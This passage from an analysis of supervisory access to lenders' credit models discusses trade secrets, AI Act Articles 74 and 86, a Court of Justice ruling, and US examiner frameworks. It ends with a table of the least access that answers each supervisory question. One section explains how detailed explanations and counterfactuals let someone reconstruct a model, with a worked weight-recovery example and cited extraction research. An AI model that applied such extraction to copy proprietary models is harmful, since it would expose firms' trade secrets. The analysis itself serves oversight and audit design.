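Casper and colleagues note that certain intermediate results could let someone reconstruct a model even if the weights are withheld, while a small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much. They propose a process for settling disputes when a firm objects to a particular request.

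Trade secrets can also leak, through people's memories as well as through files. An examiner who has studied one lender's model might later work for a competitor. EU and US law both require officials to keep what they learn secret, and in the United States a federal official who discloses trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime. Casper and colleagues argue that a firm's own developers may be a bigger risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

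Skill is probably the tightest constraint. Busuioc and colleagues cite the European Commission's early estimate that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce the entire AI Act, an estimate critics thought optimistic. Someone on that staff would have to understand both the model's weights and the lender's software. A model's inputs are often summaries of raw credit files, such as the share of accounts ever overdue, and if a supervisor calculated one of them slightly differently, it would not be testing the model the lender actually uses.

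Computing costs depend on the model. An ordinary laptop can run most conventional credit models. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs several specialised chips just to load. Inspecting the model on the firm's premises avoids this expense because the firm already has the machines.

A supervisor that holds a model takes on some responsibility for it. It has to protect the copy, keep up with each retraining and delete old versions. If it finds nothing wrong and a scandal follows, the lender will say that the supervisor had the model and never objected. A supervisor that sees only a few artifacts can more easily say that the lender remained responsible for the rest. The risk of being blamed may make some authorities reluctant to ask for a model even when they should.

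### Explanations leak too

Lenders sometimes talk as though explanations were the safe alternative to handing over the model, but a detailed explanation can give much of the model away. In the toy model, the applicant who spent 40% of his income on debts got an attribution of 0.25 for debts, compared with a baseline of 30%. For a model that simply adds up its inputs,

weight = attribution ÷ (applicant's value − baseline value)

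so the weight on debts is 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5. In the same way, the weight on missed payments is 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. His 18.2% chance of default corresponds to a *z* of −1.5, which leaves −3.0 for the constant. One fully documented explanation has revealed the entire model. Without it, someone would need the scores of three different applicants, and for a similar model with 500 inputs, the scores of 501.

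Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that this problem extends beyond simple models. They studied gradient explanations of a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises linearly with its input. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by an amount proportional to that unit's weights. An attacker can find these jumps and use them to recover the units one at a time. Milli et al. proved that the number of gradients required depends on the size of the hidden layer, not on the number of inputs. In experiments, their practical methods needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used predictions alone.

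Counterfactuals leak information about the model as well, because each one marks a point close to the decision boundary. For a linear model, the nearest counterfactual gives the ratios between all the weights, so Yadav and colleagues could use it as an audit tool. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, 2020) needed only a fairly small number of queries to build faithful copies of models trained on real data.

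A lender therefore can't assume that offering explanations instead of weights protects its model, particularly if it gives them to anyone who applies. Four standard phrases reveal very little, but the signed attributions and baselines that an examiner needs reveal much more, so the lender should send those only to people bound by secrecy. Detailed explanations also weaken the objection to inspection, because a lender that has already given its supervisor 2,200 of them has less left to protect.

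### When an EU authority can ask for the code

Under the AI Act, a bank's financial supervisor is normally also the authority that checks its high-risk credit models. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out what it can demand. The provider (the firm that developed the system) must give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them for its work. It can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if both of these are true:

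- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- it has exhausted the tests and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

The draft that Busuioc and colleagues discussed had only the necessity condition, so the final law is stricter. In effect, it requires supervisors to work through the layers in order. An examiner who wanted the invented lender's code would have to show what she had already tried and which question remained unanswered.

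Under the article, a supervisor can obtain the training data more easily than the source code. That helps in a fairness investigation, because the supervisor could use the data to train alternative models itself and see how much accuracy a fairer one would lose. But the article refers to source code and doesn't mention weights. The supervisor can't reproduce the lender's decisions from the code without the weights, and a lender could argue that this provision gives the supervisor no right to them. The supervisor might answer that it can rely on the EU's general rules for policing products, which also apply and allow unannounced inspections and the reverse engineering of samples.

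The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not Article 74, so authorities have had these powers since 2 August 2026. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, a credit model has no high-risk requirements to meet, so it is hard to see how an authority could need the code to check compliance.

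Existing models may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that began using its model in 2026 and then retrained it every year on the same inputs could argue that the design had never changed. Some lenders may well hurry to launch models before the deadline.

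The amendment also lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the firm if necessary. An equality body that suspected the invented lender could therefore get the lender's documentation through the financial supervisor.

### Explanations for the applicant under EU law

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to anyone who considers that a decision based on an Annex III system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The firm using the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. *Transparency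 towards Stakeholders* reads this right as narrower than the GDPR's, because the firm doesn't have to explain the logic behind the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the article, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) insists that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86 either. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the article before then.

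For now, the GDPR gives applicants more. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information the firm later gave her suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose for her to check what it had told her. His list included the mathematical formula, and the firm objected that this was a trade secret.

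The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025, holding that the woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. The formula alone would not have been enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The firm might satisfy the law by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual. The firm also had to explain why its account differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, stresses that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision.

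The Court ruled that a firm can't refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret, and that Austria couldn't keep a law that generally ruled out access in such cases. The firm must submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of it the applicant may see.

This is layered disclosure by court order, in which the applicant gets a readable explanation and the secret material goes to an official who can check it. Data protection authorities can also order a firm to provide any information they need for their work, and Article 74's requirement to exhaust other methods first does not apply to this power. One of them might therefore get access to the invented lender's model sooner than the financial supervisor could, but only if it were investigating the use of personal data rather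 than lending practices in general.

### What American examiners ask for

US federal law lets the OCC's examiners thoroughly examine all of a national bank's affairs, and the Bank Service Company Act extends examination to services that outside vendors perform for banks. A bank would therefore have trouble arguing that its credit model was off limits. But examiners have little official direction on when to look inside a model.

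The non-binding guidance of April 2026 replaced SR 11-7, which for 15 years had shaped how banks validate their models. The OCC expects the new version to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as deterministic rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If the invented lender were a large bank, its scoring model would be covered, but a rule that automatically refuses applicants for bankruptcy might not be.

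The OCC addressed AI more directly in November, when it announced a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the term comes from a recent executive order and covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". Under the framework, which applies to credit decisions among other uses, examiners should consider the system's purpose, its risks, the controls on it, who oversees it, how the bank would recover from a failure, and the evidence that the controls work. They should look harder when a failure would do more damage, the system is more autonomous or people supervise it less.

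This gives examiners a sensible way to choose which models to investigate. A model that refuses 2,200 people a quarter should rank well above one that sorts e-mails. But the framework creates no requirements, and its advice to banks is mostly about what they "may" document or test. As Morrison Foerster explains, the framework leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged, though it recognises that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain. An examiner who wanted signed attributions or a replay of the quarter's decisions would have to rely on her general powers and her own judgement.

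State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own material for examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that it consists of questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. State insurance regulators' AI Risk Evaluation Supplement similarly relies on exhibits that the insurer fills in. Both help examiners find out which models a firm has and who is in charge of them. A written answer can't show whether the model treats people as the firm says it does, so an examiner with doubts would still have to ask for artifacts or queries.

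The Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues goes further than any of these documents by considering what to do when nobody can explain a model well. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the firm adds adequate safeguards, but restrict such models more tightly when banks use them to calculate their capital. It also urges supervisors to train their staff. This advice seems right for lending too, but a better-performing model is not necessarily fairer, so the invented lender's supervisor would need evidence of both performance and fairness.

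### The least access that answers each question

Most of the questions that came up in examining the hypothetical lender can be answered without the model's weights. For the rest, inspecting the weights on site is nearly always enough.

| The supervisor's question | Least access that answers it | Why less won't do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender approve the two groups at different rates? | Signed log, checked against outside records | A log on its own can leave out refusals |
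| Did the notices give the real reasons? | Signed attributions, the baseline and the table of phrases, with queries to recompute a sample | The phrases hide the signs and the comparison behind them |
| Does an old file still get the same score? | The log, plus queries to the version the lender committed to | A log records only the original result |
| Does a suspected input, such as postcode, change decisions? | Query access | A counterfactual can leave the input unchanged even if it matters |
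| Which inputs account for a disparity? | A targeted surrogate with its fidelity for each group, then queries to confirm | A general surrogate can miss the disparity entirely |
| Did the disclosed model make the real decisions? | Letters from applicants or the mailing company, with a replay or a cryptographic proof for each | The lender could run a different model for real applicants |
| Is there an input that never matters? | Inspection on the premises | The input might matter for a file that nobody has tried |
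| Does the model treat some rare kind of applicant strangely? | Inspection on the premises | Random queries are likely to miss it |
| Would a fairer model be nearly as accurate? | The training data and code, on the premises | The weights describe only the model that the lender chose |
| How does the model behave when the lender can't see the tests? | A copy of the weights and code | The lender can watch what happens on its own machines |
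| Did the lender intend to disadvantage a group? | E-mails, minutes and earlier versions of the model | The current weights record what the model does and not why anyone wanted it |
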